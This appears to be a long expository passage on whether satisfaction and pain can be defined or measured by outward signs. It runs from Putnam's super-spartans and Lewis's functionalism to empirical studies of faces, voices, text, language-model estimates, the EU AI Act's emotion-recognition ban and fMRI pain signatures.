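The next example is the super-spartans, a community whose adults have trained themselves to suppress all involuntary pain behaviour. They do not wince, sweat or clench their fists. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, and will admit to it in a pleasant, even voice, but they have strong ideological reasons for never showing it. Speaks lists three links between pain and the observable world that remain in this story: super-spartans still report their pains, their young children still cry, and injuries still cause the pain.

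Putnam removes the links between pain and its usual signs and causes one at a time. He supposes that after millions of years super-spartan children are born already speaking the language and sharing the ideology, so that even babies never cry. A behaviourist might then refuse to say that the species feels pain. But suppose one adult abandons the ideology, starts to groan, and says that his pains are no worse than before. The behaviourist would have to accept, because of this one adult, that the whole species feels pain, and also that it would have been improper to say so if he had never lived. Putnam finds that absurd. To separate pain from its usual causes, he imagines a species that feels pain only in a magnetic field that does its members no detectable damage.

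In what Putnam calls the X-world, even speech is no longer a sign of pain. People there have been super-spartans for so long that they suppress all talk of pain and pretend not to know the word. An X-worlder may think that his pain is intolerable and that he will scream in another minute, and then that screaming would disgrace his family. If this story contains no hidden contradiction, the statement that someone is in pain implies nothing about behaviour, not even about how people in pain normally behave.

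A behaviourist can object that the story is untestable and therefore empty, because nobody could tell X-worlders from people who feel no pain. Putnam replies that this is true only if the evidence is limited to overt behaviour. He first considers a pattern of electrical spikes that accompanies pain in ordinary human brains, but finding it in X-worlders would prove little, since their brains might work differently. He then imagines that scientists detect a new kind of wave from human brains and find a simple scheme for decoding it into English sentences that match what the person is thinking. The same scheme also yields coherent English when applied to X-worlders, including complaints of pain. A spike could have almost any cause, but it would be an extraordinary accident if waves unconnected to thought decoded into sensible sentences. Putnam compares this inference to how scientists know that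 the sun contains cadmium. They have never heated cadmium there, but the lines in sunlight fit a large body of well-tested theory, and there is no other likely explanation.

He does not treat the waves as a new definition, because scientists might later find a second kind of wave, coming only from X-worlders, that decodes as gloating over how the first kind fooled the Earthlings. The scientists would then have good reason to doubt their reading of the first kind.

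A behaviourist could say that emitting such waves is itself behaviour, a kind of involuntary speech. But this stretches the word "behaviour" to cover events inside the skull, which behaviourists had set out to exclude from the meaning of mental words. It also doesn't help a nurse or a ministry that hoped to define satisfaction by what people visibly do.

The argument works at least as well for felt satisfaction as for pain. In a village where people believe that showing contentment brings bad luck, a farmer delighted with his harvest will complain about it to everyone he meets, yet we can call him content without contradiction. Life satisfaction is a harder case, because it is a judgement. If someone is said to judge her life a good one, but she would never think so to herself, envies nearly everyone and would be astonished to hear her life praised, it is unclear what her favourable judgement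 could consist in. A judgement may well be little more than a set of dispositions, but some of these are dispositions to think and feel, so life satisfaction does not consist entirely of outward signs either.

### Whether any difference in behaviour will do

Max Hocutt, in *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, replies that Putnam attacked a position few behaviourists had held. Most, he says, claimed only that being in pain makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave, not that everyone in pain behaves in the same obvious way. Spartans in pain need not moan, as long as they behave differently from when they are not in pain.

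The reply deals well with the first super-spartans, who will admit to pain if someone asks. It can also cover the X-worlders. A glass wrapped in thick foam survives every fall but is still fragile, because the foam interferes with a tendency that the glass still has. An X-worlder's ideology might work in the same way, interfering with a disposition to scream that he still has and would act on if he stopped caring about his family's honour.

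Hocutt's version keeps the connection between mind and behaviour by giving up the list of signs. A discoverable difference might be a groan in one person, unusual politeness in another and a preference for sitting near the door in a third. To learn which difference marks pain in a given person, an observer must already know when that person is in pain. A difference in behaviour is also not enough to show which state is present because, as Putnam points out, creatures avoid what disgusts, frightens or bores them as well as what hurts them. And a nurse who has to decide quickly which patients to treat first can't use a difference that would appear only if a patient gave up a lifelong code of conduct. Even if Hocutt has rescued behaviourism as a theory of mind, no decision system could use his version as a definition.

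A person's behaviour also depends on their other mental states. The encyclopedia gives the case of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain and leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. Any accurate statement of how his belief shows in his behaviour has to mention what he likes, so a translation meant to replace talk of the mind with talk of behaviour still has to refer to the mind.

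### Defining a state by its causes and effects

Functionalists accept that point and build on it. They identify a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, including other mental states. In the encyclopedia's deliberately simple version, pain is a state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of the state, and anxiety. It also causes wincing or moaning when the person has no stronger, conflicting desire. Super-spartans have such a desire, so they can be in pain without wincing or moaning. X-worlders can be in pain too, because their pain still makes them want it to stop.

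A definition of pain that mentions beliefs and desires looks circular if beliefs and desires need the same treatment. David Lewis, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's, showed how to avoid the circle by defining all the states together. Write down the whole theory, replace each name of a mental state with a variable, and say that some states exist that fit the description:

∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to produce y, z and w, and x tends to produce wincing or moaning)

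Someone is in pain if they have a set of states that fits this pattern and are in the state that takes the place of x. The formula contains no mental words, only injuries, behaviour and causal links. This shows why Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, can remark that functionalists and behaviourists need not be far apart in spirit. But x, y, z and w are internal states, and they can differ between two people with identical facial expressions, so a functionalist still has to find out about a person's internal states to know whether that person is satisfied.

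Lewis himself thought that a plain functional definition of pain would exclude someone who could be in pain. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980) he imagined a madman whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. Lewis also imagined a Martian who hates injury as we do, but in whom the inflation of small cavities in the feet plays the causal role that some kind of nerve activity plays in us. He thought that both could be in pain. Of the two, functionalism includes only the Martian, while the rival view, that pain is a type of human nerve activity, includes only the madman.

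Lewis's solution was to define pain first for a population. A state is pain for human beings if it plays the role of pain in nearly all of them, and an individual is in pain if he is in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. The madman is in the state that plays this role in the rest of us, so he is in pain. Lewis gave four criteria for the appropriate population: it should be the human one, it should include the individual, he should be unexceptional in it, and it should be a natural kind, such as a species.

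Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, shows that these criteria can produce a tie. Take a Martian who is as odd among Martians as the madman is among us. The Martian species includes him and is a natural kind, the human species meets the human criterion and is a natural kind, and the group of mad Martians includes him and he is unexceptional in it. Each population meets two criteria, so the theory does not determine whether he is in pain. Alward considers weighting the criteria differently, but finds that some cases need the human criterion to outweigh the criterion of being unexceptional, while others need the reverse.

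Taken literally, Lewis's rule also makes a man's pain depend on how other people are built. If most of humanity came to be like the madman, his state would no longer count as pain for human beings, and his pain would end although nothing in him had changed. It is very hard to believe that a feeling could end this way. But the rule is sensible as a way to gather evidence, by working out which inner state goes with pain in most people and then looking for that state in someone whose behaviour is unusual.

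The madman matters less to a measure of satisfaction than to a theory of mind. He does not mind his pain, so it is doubtful that relieving it would make him better off. A more important variant for a decision system is a man who desperately wants his pain to stop but whose only outward response is to snap his fingers. Functionalists can count him as suffering because his state causes the desire to be out of it, but a nurse who judges pain by winces would miss his.

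Critics also complain that defining pain by its causal role leaves out what pain feels like. Lewis denied this. He wrote that having pain and feeling pain are the same thing, so a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how it feels. In his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), he agreed that nobody can know what Vegemite tastes like without tasting it, but said that the taster gains the abilities to recognise and imagine the taste rather than learning a new fact. If he is right, an observer who had never felt contentment could in principle know every fact about other people's contentment. His opponents think the observer would still miss the fact that makes contentment worth having, which is how it feels.

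Galen Strawson gives a more extreme example than the spartans in *Mental Reality*. He describes the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs, hopes and preferences, but they cannot move or speak and have no disposition to do so. A Weather Watcher who has longed for sun all week can enjoy a fine afternoon without changing in any way that a passer-by could see.

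Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, endorses Strawson's answer to the objection that Weather Watchers do have dispositions because they would act if they had limbs. Strawson answers that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning a thing into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the right chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, because it would do so if someone arranged it into a person. Milligan counts a paralysed person, by contrast, as an agent with dispositions that the paralysis blocks, which is part of what makes the condition so frustrating.

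Strawson's case assumes that the Weather Watchers are possible, which a committed functionalist may deny. Strawson makes experience the mark of a being with a mind, and acknowledges that he is expounding an intuition without arguing for it. A moderate functionalist can still accept the Weather Watchers, since the weather causes their hopes and those hopes affect their other thoughts. Only a definition that requires outward effects has to exclude them.

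In a more ordinary example from Milligan, a man's closest friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is really water. The man has no interest in the substance, but he wants it to be water because he wants his friend to be right. He can't do anything to make it water, and because the subject bores him, he won't act out of frustration either, so no record of his choices would show this desire, even though it is sincere.

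### Stipulating a working definition

The designers of a decision system could set aside the philosophical question of what satisfaction is and define "satisfied", for their purposes, as scoring above six on a form or having made no complaint this year. Psychologists who study learning in animals did something similar when they defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. Definitions like these are easy to apply, anyone can check whether they are met, and two officials who use them will get the same result.

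Stipulating a definition does no harm as long as everyone remembers its purpose. A law can limit the alcohol in a driver's blood without defining drunkenness as exceeding that limit. People can still say that a driver under the limit was drunk, and if there are enough such drivers, they can argue for a lower limit.

They lose that ability once the stipulation becomes the only meaning. Suppose a hospital ward defines pain as a score that staff work out from patients' grimaces. A man with a broken hip lies still with a blank face and scores zero. On the ward's definition he is in no pain, and a nurse who says that the score has missed his pain contradicts herself, just as the early doctors would have done about polio. Because the ward cannot describe pain that the score misses, nothing could count as a mistake in the score, and the ward has no reason to look for a better one.

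Claims of success become empty in the same way. If a satisfying state is defined as one that animals act to keep, then "animals act to keep what satisfies them" is true by definition and not a discovery. An office that defines dissatisfaction as the number of complaints it receives can, by that definition, end dissatisfaction by closing its complaints desk. The moral argument for relieving dissatisfaction was about how things are for people, so it doesn't apply to a quantity that only shares the name.

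### Checking one sign against another

If signs are only evidence of satisfaction, someone has to show that they are good evidence. To find out whether smiles go with satisfaction, a researcher needs some way other than the smiles to tell who is satisfied.

Other behaviour alone doesn't show whether someone is satisfied. In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, a paper on making AI systems act in accordance with human values, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) argue that we cannot work out what people value from their conduct, because conduct depends on both values and beliefs. Someone who walks past a free meal may dislike the food or may think it costs money. Bodily signs are also ambiguous, since people may attribute a racing heart to attraction or to exercise, depending on what they believe.

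So researchers usually ask people whether they are satisfied. Self-report has an advantage for feelings. Putnam notes that a man can have severe polio without knowing it, but can't have a severe pain without knowing it. People can hallucinate a pink elephant, but anyone who can't tell their situation from being in pain is in pain. If someone understands the question and answers sincerely, the answer is therefore very good evidence of a strong present feeling. But an observer can't tell from the answer alone whether it is sincere, and self-report has less of an advantage for other senses of satisfaction, because people can easily be wrong about whether a desire has come true. Sennesh and Ramstead call self-report a poor measure of actual preference, though it could still be a good measure of feelings such as pain.

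Self-report is therefore another sign that needs checking. If researchers check smiles against answers and answers against smiles, their reasoning seems circular.

Putnam's discussion of length suggests a solution. Many physicists treat length as a quantity measurable in endlessly many ways, none of which defines it. When one method disagrees with several others and a known cause, such as heat, explains why, physicists correct that method, whichever it is. If "length" simply meant a relation to a standard object such as a metal bar, as some philosophers had said, nobody could say that the bar itself had grown.

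The same reasoning can put a number on the accuracy of signs that nobody has a definition to check against. Suppose a hospital has three signs of whether each patient is comfortable: the patient's own answer, a visiting relative's opinion and a camera's classification of the face. Each gives a yes or a no. Two signs agree when both are right or both are wrong. If one is right with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on a share *a* of patients, where

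*a* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which rearranges to 2*a* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

The quantity 2*p* − 1 is 0 for a sign no better than a coin toss and 1 for a perfect sign. Suppose the patients' answers match the relatives' opinions 74% of the time and the camera 66% of the time, while the relatives match the camera 62% of the time. For these agreement rates, 2*a* − 1 is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two values, which involve the patients' answers, and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of 2*p* − 1 for the answers. So 2*p* − 1 is 0.8, and the answers are right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for the relatives and 70% for the camera. The hospital can work out these accuracy rates from agreement alone, without treating any of the three signs as the truth.

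The calculation assumes that each sign is more accurate than chance and equally accurate for comfortable and uncomfortable patients. Most importantly, it assumes that the signs' mistakes are unrelated. If a patient is ashamed to complain, the nurse who asks, the relative and the camera will all be wrong at once. Such shared mistakes make the signs agree more often, so each one looks more accurate than it is. If engineers trained the camera on patients' own answers, it will have learned to classify the faces of people who deny their pain as comfortable, so it can't serve as an independent check on those answers.

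Agreement between signs also doesn't show what they measure. Patients' answers, facial expressions and posture might all reflect politeness. Researchers can test this by changing something that should affect comfort but not politeness. If all three signs improve after an anaesthetic and worsen as it wears off, pain explains the pattern far better than politeness does. Putnam used this kind of reasoning when he compared X-worlders with the sun. No single observation settles the matter, but one explanation fits everything known, while the alternatives need ad hoc assumptions.

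An observer who has several imperfect signs and knows something about what causes each one can also decide which to distrust in a particular case. For example, a nurse might meet a man with a swollen wrist who looks calm and says he is fine. Two of the three signs suggest that he is well, but it would be a mistake to go with the majority if his face and his words have the same cause. If she learns that his family considered complaining a disgrace, that would explain both, and she would have good reason to examine the wrist and ask him again in private.

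## What faces and speech show about satisfaction

If faces and speech are only evidence of how satisfied someone is, a decision system needs a measure of how strong that evidence is. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) separates three questions that researchers often treat as one: which faces people make when they feel something, how accurately observers read the feeling from the face, and how observers react to the look of a face regardless of what the person feels. The first question matters most for a system that counts smiles, because if contented people often don't smile, the system will miss them however accurately it detects smiles. Much of the older research can't answer that question because it used posed expressions, which show what people think a happy face looks like.

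### How often the face matches the feeling

The psychologist Paul Ekman held that a few basic emotions, including happiness, each have a distinct facial expression that is the same everywhere. He developed the Facial Action Coding System, which describes an expression by the muscles that move. The predicted expression for happiness is a smile, with or without the raised cheeks that wrinkle the skin around the eyes.

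Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise to test whether each emotion occurs with its predicted facial expression. When they counted only full expressions coded with Ekman's system, the average co-occurrence effect was .13. It rose to .23 when they included partial expressions and other ways of measuring them. How strongly people said they felt an emotion had an average correlation of .30 with how strongly they expressed it. The match was best for disgust and worst for surprise. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

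Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They estimated that this association may be 1.5 times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and that it was stronger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in personality and social psychology. They also objected that the main analyses left out studies that followed the same person through several situations, and that the happiness analyses left out studies of amusement. They argued that including these studies would have made the association stronger.

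The two sides disagree mainly about what to compare the numbers with. Durán and Fernández-Dols asked whether a person who feels an emotion can be expected to show it. Witkower and colleagues asked whether feeling and facial expression are related more closely than most things psychologists study. A correlation of .30 can be stronger than most in psychology and still be too weak to predict whether a person will show an emotion. Squaring it gives .09, which means that differences in reported feeling account for about 9% of the differences in expression. That is a respectable result for testing a theory, but it helps a nurse very little in judging how one patient feels.

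The dispute about amusement matters especially for satisfaction. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013), a review of laboratory experiments, separated amusement from other positive feelings. When researchers tracked the same people from one joke or film scene to the next, the average correlations between amusement and smiling ranged from .56 to .73. For pleasure in pictures, sounds, words and imagined happy scenes, the averages ranged from almost zero to .36. Contentment is much more like enjoying a picture than laughing at a joke, so adding studies of amusement would raise the figure for happiness without making a smile a better sign of contentment.

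Reisenzein and colleagues doubted that weak feelings or suppressed expressions could explain the gaps. In one experiment they describe, people left the laboratory and found themselves in a strange new room. No single part of the expected look of surprise appeared in more than a third of them.

More recently, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of pleasant feelings in *More than just smiling*. They asked 163 Dutch speakers to sit alone in front of a camera and recall times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. The participants then picked the few seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most intensely, and software coded their facial movements. Smiling was a distinctive part of the expression for eight emotions, including elation. Nine others had other distinctive movements, such as a turn of the head for interest and a raised chin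 for determination, and five, including admiration, had none. The analysis compared each emotion with the rest, so an interested person may still smile, but smiling doesn't distinguish interest from the other emotions. The researchers left out calm and peacefulness, the feelings closest to felt satisfaction, because they last longer than a typical emotion.

### Differences between people, places and situations

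*Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) argues that the way people communicate happiness, anger and other emotions varies substantially across cultures and situations, and even among people in the same situation. The same facial movements can express several emotions or none. A scowl often communicates something other than an emotional state; the person may be trying to read a distant sign.

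*Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis on emotion recognition technology (Prégent, 2026), recounts an example of Barrett's. A close-up shows a woman who appears terrified, with her mouth wide open and her eyes tightly shut. She is Serena Williams, who has just won the 2008 US Open. Anyone who had watched the match would know what her face meant, but a program that receives only the cropped picture lacks the information to interpret it. By this argument, faces can still carry information if an observer combines them with knowledge of the person and the occasion.

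A much larger study suggests that both sides are partly right. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos of births, funerals, accidents, practical jokes and other scenes. Most participants lived in North America, Europe or Japan. They described their feelings by choosing from 34 emotions, while human raters and software described their faces. The researchers used the faces to predict which emotions each video had evoked on average. With one person's face per video, the predictions correlated with the reported averages at .26 in the United States and .14 in Japan. The researchers estimated that averaging many people's faces would raise these correlations to .70 and .80.

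The study's conditions made feelings easier to read from faces. After people in pilot tests said they had held back, the researchers told participants to react in a way that would let others understand their feelings. The lower figures also describe how well one person's face predicts what the average viewer felt, not what that person felt. Cowen and colleagues could not determine how well faces predict a person's own feelings, because they did not know how consistently people had reported their own emotions. The Japanese sample had only 61 people. Several of the researchers worked at Google or at Hume AI, which develops emotion-reading software.

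The comparison between countries is the most useful part for a decision system. A model fitted to American faces had a correlation of only .01 on Japanese ones. The movements were similar, but expressions of joy, amusement and disgust were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe. Rescaling the face measurements so that both countries had the same average and spread raised the correlation to .67. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review, also reports that spontaneous expressions of happiness, sadness and fear are broadly similar across cultures but differ in intensity and frequency.

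These results count against the view that facial movements mean quite different things in different cultures. But the correction makes it hard to compare how satisfied two countries are. Giving both countries the same average removes any real difference in average feeling, along with the effect of different habits of expression.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, compared people's facial expressions with the emotions they reported. They showed 148 healthy Korean adults video clips chosen to cause joy, anxiety, sadness or no strong feeling, while a webcam recorded their faces and software scored their expressions. People who reported more joy tended to look more joyful, with a correlation of .43. The correlation was weaker for anxiety (.28), and for sadness (.14) it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

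The sad clips made people feel very sad, with a median sadness rating of 7.3 on a scale that ended at 9. But their faces hardly changed, as far as the software could tell. The median score for negative expression was 0.18, compared with 0.17 during the neutral clips. The mismatch also differed between the sexes. Women looked more joyful than men during the joyful clips without reporting significantly more joy, and they reported more sadness during the sad clips without looking sadder. A system that went by faces would have rated the women as more joyful than the men and missed their extra sadness.

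Some of the mismatch may come from the method. Participants rated the clips from screenshots after watching a whole series, so they may have misremembered what they felt. The software also scored some people's eyebrow shape or make-up as sadness and others' naturally large eyes as fear, and the researchers had to exclude these people. They had also screened out anyone with marked symptoms of depression or anxiety, so the figures may not hold for people in lasting distress, some of whom deliberately mask it.

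### One frown and ten thousand frowns

An example with invented numbers shows what a weak sign can and can't do. Suppose that 20% of the people who visit a town's clinics are in distress. Of those in distress, 35% frown. Of the others, 15% frown, perhaps because the lights are too bright. Among 1,000 visitors there are then 200 people in distress, of whom 70 frown, and 800 others, of whom 120 frown. The chance that a frowning visitor is in distress is

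70 / (70 + 120) ≈ 37%.

A visitor who frowns is nearly twice as likely to be in distress as the average visitor, but most visitors who frown are fine. The absence of a frown is even less informative. Of the 810 visitors who don't frown, 130 are in distress, so not frowning lowers the chance of distress only from 20% to 16%. A nurse who attended only to people who frown would miss 130 of the 200 who needed help.

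The same weak sign can work well for a health ministry that only wants to know how much distress each town has. If a share *d* of visitors are in distress, the share who frown is

*f* = 0.35*d* + 0.15(1 − *d*) = 0.15 + 0.20*d*, so *d* = (*f* − 0.15) / 0.20.

In the first town 19% of visitors frown, and the ministry correctly infers that 20% are in distress. If 23% frown in a second town, it can infer that 40% are in distress there. With 10,000 visitors in each town, these estimates would typically be off by only two or three percentage points due to chance. The ministry couldn't tell which visitors were in distress, but it wouldn't need to, because the rates at which people frown at the lights or suffer without frowning are steady in a large crowd.

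This works only if people in both towns frown equally readily. Suppose people in the second town are less expressive, so that 30% of the distressed and 10% of the others frown. With 40% in distress, 18% of visitors would frown, and the ministry would infer that only 15% were in distress. It would send its money to the first town, which has half as much distress. A larger sample wouldn't help, since averaging cancels out individual quirks but not a habit the whole town shares. The American model's failure on Japanese faces is a real case of the same problem.

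The arithmetic of averaging also explains why Cowen and colleagues got such different results from one face and from many. A single American viewer's recording captured 14.5% of the variation in expression that was relevant to predicting the average feeling. If one recording captures a share *s*, the average of *N* recordings captures

*Ns* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*s*).

Ten American recordings would therefore capture about 63%. In Japan, where one recording captured only 3.1%, ten would capture about 24% and a hundred about 76%.

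### Tone of voice

The sound of a voice seems to be a weaker sign of satisfaction than many people would expect. In *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026) asked 934 young adults in the United States to describe their current situation, thoughts and feelings into their phones, and to rate how content, sad and activated they felt. The researchers used the 12,285 recordings to train models and test them on people whose speech was not in the training data. Predictions of contentment correlated with people's ratings at .37 when the models used everything in the recordings, but at .15 when they used only standard measures of pitch, loudness and rhythm. The model limited to those measures predicted nearly the same level of sadness for everyone.

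The recordings may be part of the problem, since people used different phones and held them at different distances from their mouths. More advanced models that worked directly from the audio did about as well as models that used a transcript, but probably because they also picked up some of the words.

Tone is more informative when a listener knows how the speaker usually sounds. Li, Maddala and colleagues (2026) followed 289 students for more than two months in *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students*. About three times a week, an app prompted the students to record answers to questions, such as one about a place they liked to visit, and they chose emojis to show their mood. A student's voice tended to be quieter and lower in pitch than usual on days when their mood was more negative. When pitch was one standard deviation higher, the odds of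 a more negative mood were 20% lower.

Nearly all of this association was within students rather than between them, so a quiet voice was better evidence of a student having a bad day than of that student being unhappier than louder students. No voice measure predicted how lonely or accepted students felt over a week. Some of the researchers worked for the company behind the app, which has an interest in finding that voices are informative. Still, the result makes sense, and it suggests that a system that knows people well, as Hibbard expected his machines to, would learn more from their voices than a receptionist who hears each caller once.

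### What people write and say

Words carried most of the information in the phone recordings. Koch and colleagues predicted contentment at .36 from the transcripts alone, almost as well as from everything together. When they removed explicit emotion words such as "happy" and "angry", their best text method did only slightly worse, so it must also have used less direct clues. Words such as "hope" and "wish" were associated with lower contentment, perhaps because people hope and wish for what they lack. But the researchers had asked people to talk about their feelings, and people may reveal less in ordinary conversation.

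In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 people labelled 729 of their own social media posts, marking which of 27 emotions each expressed or marking it neutral. Strangers and five language models released in or before 2024 then tried to guess those labels. The researchers scored the guesses from 0 to 1, rewarding emotions the writer had marked and penalising any others. Strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored .32, those who differed in at least two of these scored .28, and the models scored .40. On average across the emotions, the models found half of what the writers had marked, but only 38% of the labels they assigned were right.

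Newer models might do better, though no reader can recover a feeling that left no trace in the post. Missing such a feeling did not count against readers in this test, because the writers marked only what they thought a post expressed. The language models also tended to agree with one another more than the human readers did, so checking one model against another would have made them look more accurate than they were. Developers often train emotion recognisers on labels from outside readers, and a recogniser trained that way learns what a post or a face suggests to strangers.

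Even when posts predict happiness, they may add little to what an official already knows. Bonner, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness*, analysed the Facebook posts of 2,644 employed US adults who had answered a questionnaire about their lives. The best language-only model predicted their happiness scores at .27. A model that used only age, gender, income and education reached .23, and adding the posts to those four facts did not significantly improve the prediction.

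Following one person over time seems more promising, as it does with tone of voice. *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees* (Hayashi, Ito and colleagues, 2026) used short diary entries that workers at two Japanese companies wrote at the end of the day. The workers also rated their happiness that day from 0 to 10. The researchers trained one language model on reports from one company and gave a second, general-purpose model no examples. They tested both on 652 reports by 11 employees of the other company. For nine of the 11, at least one model's estimates correlated with the employee's own ratings over time at .40 or more, and the highest correlation was .81.

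Accuracy depended heavily on the writer. The general-purpose model's average error ranged from less than one point for one employee to more than four for another. One employee rated every day an 8, while the models' estimates rose and fell. Another often used the stock phrase "A nice day that...", and neither model's estimates had any real connection to that person's ratings. Eleven people are too few to show how common such writers are, but a manager who relied on the estimates couldn't identify these employees without also asking for ratings.

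Some researchers have used language models to guess people's life satisfaction from written descriptions instead of asking them. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested this for 64,000 people from 64 countries in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), explains that each description listed facts such as age, education, employment and health, and how free the person felt. The models reproduced some broad patterns but did worse than traditional statistical methods, with the largest errors in countries that are underrepresented in their training data. Pataranutaporn and colleagues concluded that the guesses are not a valid or ethical substitute for asking people.

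Those were small or older models. In September 2026 researchers gave a similar task to six newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports that the guesses largely preserved the relation between life satisfaction and social and economic position, but varied much less from person to person than real answers do. We should expect some compression even from a good predictor. If a thousand people share a description and their answers run from 2 to 10, the safest guess for each is near the average. Such guesses could be useful for estimating the group's average satisfaction, but they would hide anyone in it who was miserable.

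### The European Union's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble lists satisfaction as one of these emotions. It cites serious concerns about the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the same person may express an emotion differently at different times. According to the preamble, such systems are not very reliable, do not distinguish specific emotions well and may fail outside the settings they were built for. It also cites the power that employers and schools have over the people whose emotions they would be reading.

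The evidence from faces and voices supports these doubts more strongly when a system judges one worker or pupil than when it only estimates the average mood of a large group whose members express emotion in similar ways.

The ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, but not systems that use only written text. An employer in the EU could not use a camera to estimate how happy each worker is, but this ban would not stop the employer from using a language model to estimate it from the workers' daily reports. The distinction makes sense if the worry is intrusion on the body, but it is harder to defend if the worry is unreliability, because estimates from text are also often wrong about individuals. Outside work and education, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk.

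Reliability may also be the less durable of the two reasons. Prégent notes that the Act justifies its limits on emotion recognition mainly by technical unreliability and by how companies use and handle data, and argues that systems which read emotions accurately would harm privacy further. With an accurate system, an employer would be less likely to misjudge a worker's feelings, but the worker could no longer decide whether to reveal them.

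## What brain activity shows about satisfaction

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist and utilitarian Francis Ysidro Edgeworth imagined an instrument that would measure pleasure without relying on faces and voices as signs of feeling. His hedonimeter was "a psychophysical machine, continually registering the height of pleasure" that a person experiences. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he wanted to turn utilitarianism into an exact science that could maximise the pleasure of a given set of sentient beings.

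He admitted that the readings would diverge from what people consciously felt, but only "according to a law of errors". Astronomers' measurements of a star's position scatter around the true position in the same way, so averaging enough of them cancels most of the error.

Brain scanning looks like a way to build the hedonimeter. A patient can keep his face still or say that he is fine, but he has much less control over the flow of blood in his brain. Putnam's imaginary scientists relied on brain waves for the same reason, to detect pain in people who denied having any. Scanning also doesn't depend on translating words such as "content", which may have no exact equivalent in Dutch or Korean.

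### Building a measure of pain

Researchers have made the most progress with pain. In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) scanned 20 healthy people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. During the scans, they heated each person's left forearm for ten seconds at a time and asked for ratings on a nine-point scale. They used four temperatures, adjusted so that each person felt one as harmless warmth and the other three as increasing levels of pain.

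The next step was to fit a model to the ratings. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes. An algorithm gave a weight to each cube in regions that earlier research had linked to pain, choosing weights that brought the predictions close to the ratings. If *x*₁ is the activity in the first cube and *w*₁ is its weight, then, apart from a constant,

predicted pain = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

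Suppose there were only two cubes, with weights of 2 and −1. Activity of 3 and 1 would give a prediction of 5, but activity of 3 and 4 would give 2. The first cube is equally active both times, so the prediction depends on the pattern across both cubes. Wager and colleagues called their set of weights a neurologic signature.

A model with so many weights can fit its own data by chance. The researchers therefore fitted it to data from 19 people, predicted the ratings of the twentieth, and repeated this for each of the 20 people. The predictions were off by about one point on average, and their correlation with the ratings was .74.

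They then kept the weights fixed and tested 33 new people in a different scanner. The signature classified 93% of the painful conditions as painful and 93% of the warm ones as painless, although the researchers had to reset the cut-off for the new scanner. Within each person, the signature response was always higher for the painful condition than for the painless one.

Another test involved 40 people who had recently gone through a break-up and still felt rejected. Looking at a picture of the former partner made them feel about as bad as the heat did, and it activated many of the same brain regions. The signature response was still stronger for the heat than for the picture in 95% of them, and it distinguished the former partner from a friend no better than chance. In the last test, 21 people received remifentanil, a strong opioid painkiller. At the peak dose the signature response fell by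 53%. It fell just as far when the researchers had told people that they were getting no drug, so expecting relief can't explain the drop.

All of these volunteers were healthy, but the signature has since passed at least one test in patients. *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo* reports that the signature responded to an anti-inflammatory drug in people with arthritic knees.

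### Regions that many states activate

Inferring a feeling from a single active brain region, as much popular writing about brain scans does, is unsafe if other states activate that region too. *Brain activity associated with pain in inherited erythromelalgia*, a study of a rare disorder that causes attacks of burning pain, notes that other attention-grabbing stimuli also activate the so-called pain regions. Injuries or similar stimuli activate them even in people born unable to feel pain. And when surgeons directly stimulate one of these regions, they rarely cause pain.

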